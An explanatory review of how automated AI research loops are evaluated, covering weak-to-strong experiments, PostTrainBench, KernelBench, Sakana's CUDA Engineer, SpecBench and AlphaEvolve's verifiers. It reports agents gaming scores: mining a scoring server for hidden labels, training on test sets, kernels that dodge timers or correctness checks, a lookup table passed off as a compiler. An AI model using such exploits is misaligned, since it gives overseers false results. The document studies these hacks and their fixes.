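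Models with different weaknesses can also get similar scores. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.663 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.652. Li and colleagues computed measures from the logs that showed GPT-5.5 was better at turning its ideas into working code, while Gemini was better at keeping its gains and recovering from setbacks. The final score does not show these differences, which anyone trying to improve either model would need to know.

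A final score also doesn't distinguish a new idea from a well-executed old one. Li and colleagues took the best solution from each model on each task, 252 in all, and used language-model judges to look for new methods. The judges found them in only three solutions. The rest mostly adapted or combined established techniques, which can also earn a high score.

### Nine agents on an open alignment problem

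*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a team at Anthropic had agents work on an open research problem, with performance gap recovered (PGR) as the score.

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and their feedback will then contain mistakes that the system could have avoided. Researchers can study a small version of this problem now by using a weak model in place of the person. The weak model labels some data, often wrongly, and a stronger model trains on those labels. If the stronger model only imitates the labels, it learns the mistakes too. The research question is how to train it to perform as well as it would have with correct labels.

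Most alignment research has no agreed measure of success, but this problem is outcome-gradable, meaning a program can score the result without anyone judging how the agent reached it.

Wen and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. In the main experiment, the models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four existing methods on this task, and the best PGR they reached on the held-out test data was 0.23.

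The team then started nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents. Each worked in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment with tools for training models and code for the existing methods. The agents could post findings to a shared forum and copy one another's code. None had the correct labels. They sent predictions to a separate server, which returned the PGR.

The team gave each agent a different and deliberately vague research direction. In a comparison run without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions, and finished with a lower PGR. Making the agents follow a fixed sequence of steps, from proposing an idea to running the full experiment, also worked worse than letting them organise themselves. When they organised themselves, they tended to test an idea with little compute before starting a full training run.

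The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days. This took about 800 agent-hours and cost roughly $18,000 in computing and model fees, or about $22 per agent-hour. Several successful methods came from directions the team had expected to fail. One, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose weak labels fitted the way the strong model already grouped similar examples. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, estimated how often the teacher was wrong on each kind of example and corrected its labels using the strong model's predictions.

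The comparison with 0.23 somewhat favors the agents, because two people spent a week tuning known methods, while the agents had 800 hours and could invent new ones. A human team with the same time and freedom might have scored much higher. Even so, the agents produced several distinct methods that worked far better than the tuned ones, and Wen and colleagues say they understood and checked these methods in much less time than they would have needed to invent them.

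### High scores that left the problem unsolved

The agents also raised the PGR in ways that had nothing to do with supervising a stronger model. Wen and colleagues had removed the patterns they thought an agent could exploit, but they did not predict the ones the agents found.

Besides the chat data, the team built a mathematics task and a coding task, in which the models judged whether a proposed solution was correct. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right. In coding, the team had collected solutions from several language models so that no single model's style would reveal the labels. An agent worked out how to group the solutions by the model that wrote them, and some groups were right more often than others. Agents also wrote and ran tests on the coding solutions.

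Running the code can show whether it works, but this uses neither the teacher's labels nor the student's knowledge. The experiment was meant to represent a situation where nobody can check the answer directly, so the method would not help there. The team therefore let the agents search only on the chat data, which had proved harder to exploit, and kept mathematics and coding for testing the finished methods.

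The scoring server created further problems because agents could submit as often as they liked. In one extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the luckiest score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this. Agents also used the server's responses to recover some of the hidden test labels. Wen and colleagues accept that unlimited submissions had in effect turned their test set into a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, though they don't estimate by how much.

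Capping submissions helped only when the cap was extremely tight, at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same hacks again. A cap reduces the number of scores an agent sees but leaves each score just as informative. It also does little about shortcuts in the data, which an agent can find by studying the examples. One-bit feedback of the kind Bertran and colleagues used would leak fewer labels, but it would not remove the shortcuts either.

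As a further safeguard, the team made half of each held-out test out-of-distribution data, meaning data that differ systematically from the training data. A trick that works only on the training data should fail there. In mathematics and coding, the shortcuts still worked. The out-of-distribution mathematics problems came from a different competition, and the coding problems were harder ones from the same collection, but neither change seems to have removed the patterns the shortcuts relied on. The most common answer can be a good guess on a new set of problems too, and grouping solutions by author keeps working as long as the authors stay the same. Out-of-distribution data expose a shortcut only if they break the pattern behind it, and the team could hardly have chosen data to break patterns it did not know about.

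Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods on entirely new datasets, and they tested two of the methods from the chat data this way, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method beat the human-tuned ones on both mathematics and coding. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker on coding.

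They also tried the method with a PGR of 0.78 at production scale, on preference data for Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the held-out score by half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the large model's initial preferences between replies being too weak to correct the labels, and suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences would have helped. They report no production trial of the method that reached 0.97.

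### A fixed and hidden evaluation

Anthropic's agents at least had a stable test. In many earlier systems for machine-learning research, the agent itself split the data into training and validation sets, ran the evaluation and reported the result. These systems tended to improve for some hours and then get worse, which researchers attributed to overfitting.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *AIRA2*. AIRA2, a research agent from Meta, evolves a population of programs and competes in past Kaggle contests. Before the search starts, the software around the agents makes a fixed split of the labelled data. The agents train on 80% of it. Another 10% is used to score programs during the search, and the agents see those scores but not the labels. The system keeps the last 10% out of the search and uses it to choose which program to submit. A separate process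 runs every evaluation, so no agent reports its own results.

The table compares this arrangement with one in which the agents evaluated themselves. The figures are average percentile ranks on the contests' leaderboards, where 100 is first place.

| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hidden and external | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Chosen and reported by the agent | 56.8 | 56.3 |

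Two more days of work brought nothing when the agents marked themselves, and about four points when they did not. (The text of the paper gives the benefit of the fixed evaluation as 13.0 and 18.4 points, a little less than the differences in its own table.)

Hambardzumyan and colleagues then found that very little of the benefit came from choosing the winner on unseen data. Choosing on the 10% that had guided the search gave almost the same result, and performance on the real test kept rising either way. If the agents had been memorising the search data, the programs chosen on those data should have done worse on that test as the search continued. They conclude that earlier systems suffered mainly from inconsistent measurement. Candidates won because they had drawn an easy validation split, or because a bug in the agent's evaluation code had produced a perfect score, which then blocked every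 later improvement.

This seems to contradict Anthropic's experience, where reusing the same test did cause problems, but differences between the systems could explain it. An AIRA2 candidate might take hours to train, and the agents got one score for each finished program. Anthropic's agents could query the server as often as they liked and had time to study the results it returned. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting may appear as agents get more computing power.

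### When the agent can find the test set

An agent must not have access to the held-out test used to evaluate it. PostTrainBench uses well-known public tests and gives its agents internet access, so only the instructions keep them from training on the answers. A language-model judge then reads each run's code and data. If it finds a violation, the run gets the untrained base model's score.

As Rank and colleagues added more agents to their leaderboard, they audited every new run in this way. The audit produced 23 flags for contamination (test material in the training data) across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, which leads the leaderboard, had 12 of them in 84 runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, in second place, had none.

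Some violations were blatant. One agent downloaded 448 graduate-level science questions from the test and repeated them ten times in its training data, writing in a code comment that this was to overfit. Others copied test questions into scripts that supposedly generated synthetic examples, and in one case Opus 4.6 changed only the function names in the copied problems. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's own instruction-trained model.

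Other cases are harder to classify. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on test data for function calling, which measures whether a model can call software tools correctly. The public copy of that dataset labels the test questions "train", and the agent often failed to notice. Opus 4.6 studied which test questions its model got wrong and wrote new training examples aimed at those failures. This would be good practice with a validation set, but doing it with the test set makes the score useless as an estimate of performance on anything else.

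Rank and colleagues think the results suggest that more capable agents are better at finding such routes. Opus 4.6 fits this pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost as well with no flagged violations, so capability cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers also warn that their judge may have missed violations or flagged runs that had none.

Even a legitimate high score can overstate how good a model is overall. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small Gemma models to score 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. But Google had trained its version to hold conversations, reason, write code and refuse unsafe requests, among other things. The agent only had to improve the score on one test, which would not drop if the model got worse at anything else.

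### A metric the agent never questioned

Academic benchmarks come with a metric that many people have already examined, but a company that uses a research loop on its own product has to invent one. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports on twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments with Karpathy's method in Amazon's book recommendation system.

One of their two loops sorted books into a hierarchy of groups, from broad to narrow, so that similar books would end up together. The main score was "weighted coherence", a measure of how alike the books in a group are at each of the top three levels:

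coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

The agent found that it could raise this score by allowing more groups. Books in smaller groups are naturally more alike, and at the deeper levels many groups shrank to a single book. The score went up, but the hierarchy became useless for browsing. Chandran and colleagues restricted the number of levels and added measures of whether the books in each group shared a genre and whether the group was large enough to use. The agent then worked on the revised target, but none of the 15 runs, which included more than 150 experiments in total, met all three criteria at once.

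Chandran and colleagues call this failure "metric fixation". The agent never suggested that the metric might be wrong or that the targets might conflict. It could not change the scoring code, which they regard as a protection against gaming. That restriction does protect against tampering, but it did not prevent the single-book groups, which resulted from correctly calculating a badly chosen metric.

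The long series of failures persuaded the team that the model could not meet all the criteria on its own, so they designed a separate processing step to handle the conflict. A person also suggested combining data on the books' content with data on customers' behaviour, which led to the project's highest coherence, 0.735, compared with 0.348 for the version engineers had tuned by hand.

The other loop built a system that finds books similar to one a customer has bought. It scored each version by how often the customer's next purchase was among the six nearest books. The rate rose from 3.79% to 6.90%, which the paper reports as a 1.82-fold improvement. That result came from the best of the 11 dates on which the team evaluated the final model. A fairer summary is the average over all 11 dates, which was 6.18%, a 1.63-fold improvement.

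The agent in this loop once noticed that about 83% of the catalogue was missing from the system because nobody had bought those books together with others. It wrote a method for placing them by their text alone, although nobody had asked for this and it did not raise the score. The agent could notice the gap because the team had included statistics about the data in its instructions, which suggests that whether an agent pursues unmeasured goals depends partly on what its operators show it. Neither metric has yet been checked against what customers do, although online trials are under way.

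### Saturation

A benchmark can also stop working because it saturates. As candidates' scores approach the maximum, the remaining differences come from a handful of tasks, and the benchmark no longer separates a strong candidate from a stronger one.

Flaws in the tasks matter more at that stage. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) explains why the company stopped using a popular programming benchmark in February. OpenAI had helped create the benchmark, which has 500 problems from real software projects. OpenAI staff examined 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests or misleading descriptions in 82 of them (59.4%), or about one in six of the full 500. They also found that models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. When scores on such a benchmark are close to the maximum, a gain may mean that a model has remembered what a faulty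 test expects.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has had a different difficulty in measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR needs both tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its newly enlarged set had relatively few tasks beyond the latest models' abilities. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes how this shortage made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 imprecise. The estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Many of the longest tasks also lacked a measured human time, so METR had to estimate how long a person would take.

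Harder tasks solve part of the problem. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results from November, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. It gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier results. At that rate, a task set would be out of date in about eight months if its longest task took a person four times the current horizon. Building a longer set means paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each task, or guessing how long they would need.

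Much research also has no checkable answer. METR therefore added tasks that depend on judgment, and the models did worse on them, according to Newsroom America. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its researchers considered none of them useful. To reach that verdict, METR had to have its own staff assess the proposals. This is slower and more expensive than running a test script, and it brings in the assessors' opinions of what makes an evaluation useful.

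## Compilers, test suites and speed measurements

When a loop's candidates are programs, a computer can do most of the checking without a paid expert. It usually compiles each program, runs tests on it and then times it. A program can pass all three steps and still be useless, because each step checks only one narrow property.

A compiler translates source code into machine instructions and checks the code's syntax and types. It rejects a program with a missing bracket but accepts a sorting program that returns its input unsorted. *Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write code for graphics chips and at one point rewarded it for code that merely compiled or ran. The model began to produce code that compiled but was not necessarily correct.

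A test checks only the inputs somebody chose. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, so even a million tests cover almost none of them. Programmers trust tests anyway, because code written in good faith usually handles untested inputs the same way as tested ones. That assumption is weaker for code that a search selected because it passed the tests.

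A timer measures one workload on one machine, so a speedup may differ on another. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) optimised code for Nvidia's A100 chip, where the median speedup was 1.42, but the same code had a median speedup of 1.18 on an RTX 3090. Timings also vary from run to run, so the team tested each candidate on a dedicated chip for 30 minutes, alternating it with the reference code in random order. They repeated the measurement on a second chip for any speedup above threefold.

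### A fast kernel that does no work

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out a step such as multiplying two matrices on a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that trains most AI models. Programmers often write kernels in CUDA, a programming system from the chipmaker Nvidia. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run, so they are an obvious target for automated research.

KernelBench, the most widely used benchmark for this work, has 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Each comes with a reference version in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The evaluator compiles the candidate, runs both versions on random inputs, compares the outputs, and divides the reference's running time by the candidate's to get a speedup. The outputs need only agree within a tolerance, because adding the same numbers in a different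 order can give a slightly different total.

Baronio and colleagues found that KernelBench ran the reference immediately before the candidate kernel, and that the candidate could receive the same piece of memory, with the reference's answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the answer could therefore pass the comparison with the reference. By the same logic, so could a kernel that reserved memory for its answer and returned without writing anything there. Such a kernel is legal code, so it would compile, and it would take almost no time to run. The team fixed the flaw by running the candidate first.

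A loose tolerance can have a similar effect. If every correct output lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and the tolerance is 0.01, a kernel that always returns zero passes.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a research loop for writing GPU kernels. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) describe how language models translated each KernelBench task into CUDA and then proposed faster versions in batches of four, with the best earlier kernels in the prompt. Each kernel cost about $15 and took less than two hours to produce. The system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.34 times across all tasks. The project page listed much larger speedups for individual operations, up to 381 times for one and 147 times for another.

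Halfacree (2025) reports in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that, before the announcement, the company threw out some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. After the announcement, outsiders tested the published kernels and could not confirm the speedups. The Twitter user main_horse helped identify the reason. The system had, as the newsletter Import AI (2025) put it, "marked its own homework" by using a memory exploit it had found in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

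Within days Sakana apologised, said it had closed many of the loopholes and promised to revise the results. In an addition to the original report, the company described the exploit as occurring in "a small percentage of cases", but in the public statement that Halfacree reproduces, it wrote "a number of cases" and added that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks.

Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revision in September as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the system on the 200 simpler tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. They then excluded the more than 80 tasks with known weaknesses, such as outputs that were close to zero or barely depended on the input, and the average speedup fell to 1.49. Sakana's announcement page now has this paper's abstract in place of the original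 claims.

Two of the excluded tasks show how different these weaknesses can be. One applies a computationally intensive operation to a three-dimensional array, averages the result to leave a single number at each position, and then applies a softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. A list of one number always rescales to exactly 1, so the output is the same constant everywhere. A kernel that filled in the constant ran 124 times as fast as the reference. More tests would not expose this shortcut, because it gives the right answer for every possible input. The flaw is in the task, whose output does not depend on the large computation it requires.

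The other task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. The PyTorch reference builds the full diagonal matrix and multiplies by the zeros too. For 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, that takes a billion multiplications, when a million would do. Sakana's system found the shortcut, and its kernel ran 51 times as fast. Lange, Sun and colleagues list the result among their "cheating" kernels. Li, Wang and colleagues present a speedup of 64 on the same task as a showcase of their model's abilities.

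Both descriptions are defensible. The kernel does everything the task requires, and anyone running the slow version would benefit from it. But a competent programmer would not have written the slow version, so the figure reflects the slow reference more than the model's skill with graphics chips. The CUDA-L1 team's average speedup of 3.12 covers all 250 tasks, including those that Sakana later excluded, and should probably be lower for the same reason. The team's median of 1.42 is a better guide.

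### Recurring kernel hacks and their fixes

Teams that train models on kernel tasks have seen many more hacks, because training reinforces whatever scores well. The table combines the hacks reported by Li, Wang and colleagues; Baronio and colleagues; and Tehrani, Emara and colleagues in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026).

| Hack | What the code does | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Work off the clock | Starts the computation on a parallel queue that the timer does not cover | Wait for every queue to finish before stopping the timer |
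| Late work | Returns a placeholder that computes the answer only when the correctness check reads it | Require an ordinary block of numbers, already in memory, before stopping the timer |
| Smaller problem | Reduces the batch size or the dimensions of the input | Forbid it in the instructions, and inspect suspicious gains |
| Stored answers | Returns an earlier result if the new input sits at the same memory address, which sometimes falls within the tolerance | The same |
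| Borrowed reference | Calls the PyTorch version, sometimes only after its own kernel has failed | Reject code that contains PyTorch's built-in operations or a fallback |
| Decorative kernel | Runs a kernel that copies data, adds zero or multiplies by one, while PyTorch does the work | Have a language model read the code |
| Idle kernel | Defines a kernel that the program never runs | Trace the program to see whether it can reach the kernel |

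The first hack was the most damaging. In an early version of CUDA-L1, 82 of the 250 kernels used it, and the reported overall speedup was 18-fold.

The scoring rule helps to explain the appeal of borrowing the reference. Baronio and colleagues gave an incorrect kernel 0 and a correct one

score = 0.3 + (reference time / kernel time)

A copy of the reference runs as fast as the reference and scores 1.3, while a correct kernel that the model wrote itself but that takes twice as long scores 0.8. A model that rarely writes a correct kernel gets nearly all its reward from copying, so training teaches it to copy. The team saw this often with a small model and less with a larger one. The larger model found a subtler version, rewriting the trivial operations in a sequence and leaving the expensive one to PyTorch.

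Changing the measurement is a more reliable fix than adding rules about the code. Once the timer waits for every queue, the agent gains nothing by moving work to another queue, however it writes the code. Rules about the code catch only the patterns that somebody has foreseen. For example, tracing whether the program can reach a kernel does not catch a kernel that runs but only copies data. Tehrani and colleagues therefore have GPT-5 read every kernel that passes the trace, using a list of known hacks and an extra category for unknown ones. Li, Wang and colleagues consult a second model whenever the reward jumps, and show it the three most similar cases from a growing database of hacks. They also cap very large rewards so that one suspicious success cannot dominate the training.

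Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* gives AlphaEvolve users similar advice. It recommends rejecting programs that use certain powerful commands, checking that the code outside the editable section has not changed, and validating the winning programs on held-out data.

A good part of the progress in kernel writing holds up under better evaluators. Tehrani and colleagues tested their agent on an extended KernelBench without the degenerate tasks. It solved 97.4% of the problems and beat PyTorch's own optimising compiler on 72.9% of them, with an average speedup of 2.12. Outside contests are harder to game, since the contestants do not control the evaluation. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents wrote every line of the kernels that won the team a first, a second and a third place at one such contest in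 May 2026. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* now produces correct kernels for all 250 tasks in the original KernelBench, so correctness on that benchmark no longer separates strong systems.

### SpecBench: visible tests and hidden combinations

A kernel is short enough for a person to read, but agents now write programs of tens of thousands of lines. Often nobody reads these programs, so the tests are the only check. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far such tests can mislead.

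Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a parser for a simple data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000. (These are the lengths of reference programs that pass all the tests.) The agent gets a written specification, some skeleton code and a set of visible tests, each of which covers one feature. A second set of tests, which the agent never sees, combines the features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that a query can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. A hidden test might do all three in one query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

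gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Zhao and colleagues made about 2,000 runs, combining Codex, Claude Code and several open-weight models with three search methods, including Karpathy's rule of keeping the best version so far. Nearly all the agents came close to a perfect visible score, but their hidden scores varied enormously.

The gap tends to grow with the size of the program. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grows by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. (The abstract gives 28 and does not mention that the figure describes the worst runs.) The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

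The larger gaps on long tasks may come from sparser testing rather than from length itself. The short tasks have 53 visible tests on average and the long ones 54, although the long programs are about nine times the size, so the agent has far fewer visible tests per line on a long task. Some of the test sets are also very small. The SQL database task has 11 hidden tests, so each one is worth nine points.

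Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test tended to have smaller gaps, but Claude Code with Opus 4.6, despite being a strong model, had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three search methods.

Longer searches did not close the gap either. Codex and Claude Code began with fairly small gaps that widened later in the search, and the worst runs often got worse. Keeping the best version found so far made the typical gap steadier but did not eliminate it.

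A search can replace a program with a worse one that scores higher on the visible tests. In one run, Codex had written a genuine C compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. The new "compiler" looked up each program in the table and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search method kept it.

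*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the same team, looked for the same pattern in optimisation tasks. Three models worked on 43 kernels from KernelBench and ten problems from ALE-Bench, a set of hard scheduling and packing problems. On KernelBench, the agents saw the speedup of the kernel in isolation, and the hidden measure was the training speed of a whole model that used it. On ALE-Bench, they saw the score on a few cases, and the hidden measure was the score on the full set. The team counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it improved the visible score but not the hidden one, which was true of 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of the ALE-Bench ones. On KernelBench, the difference between the share of tasks with a visible gain and the share with a real one grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

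### Hacking or unfinished engineering?

"Reward hacking" is a strong term for these gaps. A program can pass simple tests and fail complicated ones because the agent gamed the tests or because it was not capable enough to finish the job.

Zhao and colleagues give several reasons for the name. The specification states that people will use the features in combination, so the hidden tests should add no new requirements. The reference programs pass both the visible and hidden tests, so the tasks are possible. An agent that stops at a perfect visible score has therefore raised that score above its real compliance with the specification, which they regard as a direct case of the definition by Skalse and colleagues.

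That last step goes too far, because a gap between one program's visible and hidden scores does not show that a proxy is hackable. Under that definition, one candidate must beat another on the proxy while actually being worse. The lookup table fits because it replaced a better compiler. On the database task, many agents wrote separate code for each feature, with no shared record of which columns belonged to which table. One such program passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. It still did better than the skeleton it started from on both the visible and hidden tests, and its visible score rose because the features worked one at a time. Zhao and colleagues say that this kind of failure was not deliberate, and they found that it was the most common kind, while deliberate exploits were rare.

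The larger gaps of weaker models also fit the simpler explanation. Building parts that work together is harder than building them separately, so weaker models should fail more of the hidden tests even if no agent games them. But the trend does not rule out hacking. Kevin's developers saw more hacking from their weaker model, since a model that cannot do the task has no other way to score.

Showing the agents tests of combined features separates the two explanations better. If an agent had the ability but no reason to use it, the gap should shrink. The gap shrank from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database. It hardly changed on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents could not do the work, and it grew by 25 points on the C compiler.

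A compiler written without reference to SpecBench supports the same conclusion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000-line program, called Claude's C Compiler, under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, and nearly all its failures came from compiling invalid programs that it should have rejected. Its developers had relied on a well-known set of more than 900 valid test programs, so no test had penalised this fault. About half of SpecBench's hidden tests for the task come from that same set, which must have raised the compiler's score. Zhao and colleagues count the gap between the visible and hidden scores as reward hacking too, but it looks much more like an ordinary omission. The failures also weaken their claim that the hidden tests only combine what the visible ones cover, because the visible tests for this task check features of valid programs.

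The earlier study's rule is closer to the formal definition, since it requires a gain on the proxy with no real gain. But it makes no allowance for noise or small effects. Suppose a kernel takes up 2% of training time and an agent makes it 1.3 times as fast. Total training time falls by less than half a percent, and ordinary variation in timing could easily turn that into an apparent loss. The rule would then count a real improvement as hacking. The rise in hacking between 10 and 100 steps may also be partly an artifact of the rule, because a search can count as hacking only once it has improved its visible score, and more searches do so over time.

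Reading the code is a more direct way to tell the cases apart. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy and compared ways of detecting it. A language model that read the solutions was highly effective in clear cases, and held-out tests added very little. The agents cheated much more often on nine problems with faulty tests, some of which contradicted the problem statement. One problem's expected output was arbitrary, so an agent could hardly pass without hard-coding the answers or changing the tests.

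## Numerical verifiers and proof checkers in mathematics

Programs that check mathematical objects numerically often have the same weakness as test suites, because a condition may have to hold at infinitely many points and a program can test only some of them. Mathematicians can prove that the condition holds at every point, and a computer can then check the proof.

### What AlphaEvolve's evaluators could measure

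Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several. In most of the problems, the goal is to find the largest or smallest possible value of some quantity. An evaluator that scores examples can show that a value is achievable, but not that it is the best possible. The kissing number, for instance, is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record, which proves that the kissing number is at least 593. The best proven upper limit is 868. Lowering that limit requires a proof that covers every possible arrangement, and the team had no way to use AlphaEvolve for such proofs.

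The form of the score affected how well the searches went. In one problem, which asks for an arrangement of cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders led to a faster and more successful search than a count of the cylinders that touch. The count gives no credit for moving two cylinders closer together. The kissing-number evaluator also gave partial credit. Each sphere had radius 1, so two spheres overlapped if the distance d between their centres was less than 2, and the evaluator added a penalty of 2 − d for each overlap. A total penalty of zero meant a valid arrangement.

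Some searches drifted towards trivial solutions. Sidorenko's conjecture is an inequality about how often certain small patterns of connections occur in a large network. A uniform network gives equality, so a program looking for a violation can come very close to one by proposing a nearly uniform network, which is uninformative. The team added a penalty for such candidates, but AlphaEvolve still found no counterexample.

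### Conditions that must hold everywhere

Suppose a search is looking for the smallest constant c for which

f(x) = x² − 0.7x + c

is never negative between x = 0 and x = 1. The lowest point of the curve is at x = 0.35, where x² − 0.7x equals −0.1225, so the right answer is 0.1225. A verifier that checks only x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 finds the lowest values at 0.3 and 0.4, where x² − 0.7x equals −0.12. It therefore accepts c = 0.12, which beats the true optimum and is wrong.

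The error is small because the curve is fixed and gentle. If the search can also choose the function, it can add the term −A sin²(10πx). This term is zero at all 11 sample points and falls as low as −A between them, so the verifier detects no change however large A is. If the score rewards functions with a low average, the term lowers the average by A/2, and increasing A improves the score without limit. Checking every thousandth instead of every tenth doesn't help, because the search can use sin²(1000πx) instead, which is zero at all those points.

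AlphaEvolve exploited a gap of this kind in the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted. The problem concerned the overlap between a function and a shifted copy of itself, which the evaluator computed by numerical integration, a method that also samples a function at chosen points. When AlphaEvolve could propose any function, it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. The team calls an evaluator with such a gap a leaky verifier.

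If they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width. The overlap between such a function and its shifted copy changes linearly between whole-step shifts, so its highest and lowest values occur at those shifts. Checking that finite set of shifts therefore covers all the shifts in between. On a related problem, where candidates were step functions from the start, AlphaEvolve lowered the best upper bound on a constant from 1.50992 to 1.5032.

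A limit on how steeply a function can change also makes sampling safe. Let L be the steepest slope and h the distance between sample points. No point is further than h/2 from a sample, so the function cannot dip more than Lh/2 below its value at the nearest sample. In the example with c, the slope never exceeds 1.3. With samples 0.001 apart, a verifier that requires a value of at least 0.00065 at every sample would accept nothing smaller than c = 0.12315, which is slightly too high but is a valid bound.

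Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain it, and needs no slope limit in advance. If x lies between 0.3 and 0.4, then x² lies between 0.09 and 0.16 and 0.7x between 0.21 and 0.28, so f(x) lies between c − 0.19 and c − 0.05. For c = 0.13, this range includes both negative and positive numbers, so it doesn't show whether f(x) is always positive, but narrower pieces give narrower ranges. Cutting the stretch from 0 to 1 into 100 equal pieces is enough to prove that x² − 0.7x + 0.13 is positive throughout. For c = 0.12, no number of pieces would yield a proof, because the claim is false. The program rounds the bottom of each range down and the top up, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster of New York University uses this technique in proofs about fluids, according to a talk abstract that theHigherGeometer (2026)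 posted on Mastodon.

Rational arithmetic, which stores fractions exactly, also removes rounding errors, but it leaves the gaps between sample points unchecked. It would not have prevented the false answer of 0.12, which involved no rounding.

Such guarantees make verification slower. For one problem, the score depended on the last point where a function changes sign. The team compared a fast, leaky verifier that used floating-point numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used rational arithmetic. For another, about the size of polynomials on a circle, they searched with a moderately fine set of sample points, then rechecked the results with more points. A leaky verifier can be good enough to guide the search if a strict one makes the final selection, but much of the search may be wasted on candidates that the strict verifier will reject.

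An approximate answer can sometimes be made exact. In the kissing problem, rounding usually kept the total penalty from reaching exactly zero, but once the total fell below about 10⁻²⁰, simple mathematical results were enough to prove that the arrangement could be made exact.

Numerical results also helped researchers correct a mistake of their own. Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants made a certain inequality about polynomials true, and used AlphaEvolve to check. Its results suggested that other pairs worked too. The team traced the discrepancy to a condition they had overlooked, that the polynomial's roots must add up to zero, and conjectured two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician later proved.

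### How a proof checker works

Lean, the proof checker that most of this work uses, checks proofs the way a compiler checks types in a program. A compiler checks, for example, that a function meant to return a whole number does not return text. In Lean, a theorem is a type, like "whole number" or "text", and a proof is a program of that type. A type in Lean can state that there are infinitely many primes, and only a valid proof of that statement has that type.

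People and AI systems rarely write out every step of a proof. They use tactics, which are programs that fill in routine reasoning, and Lean assembles the output into a complete proof. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, then checks each step against the rules of logic. It rejects a bad step wherever it came from, so people can accept a proof even when they don't trust the tactics or the AI agent that produced it.

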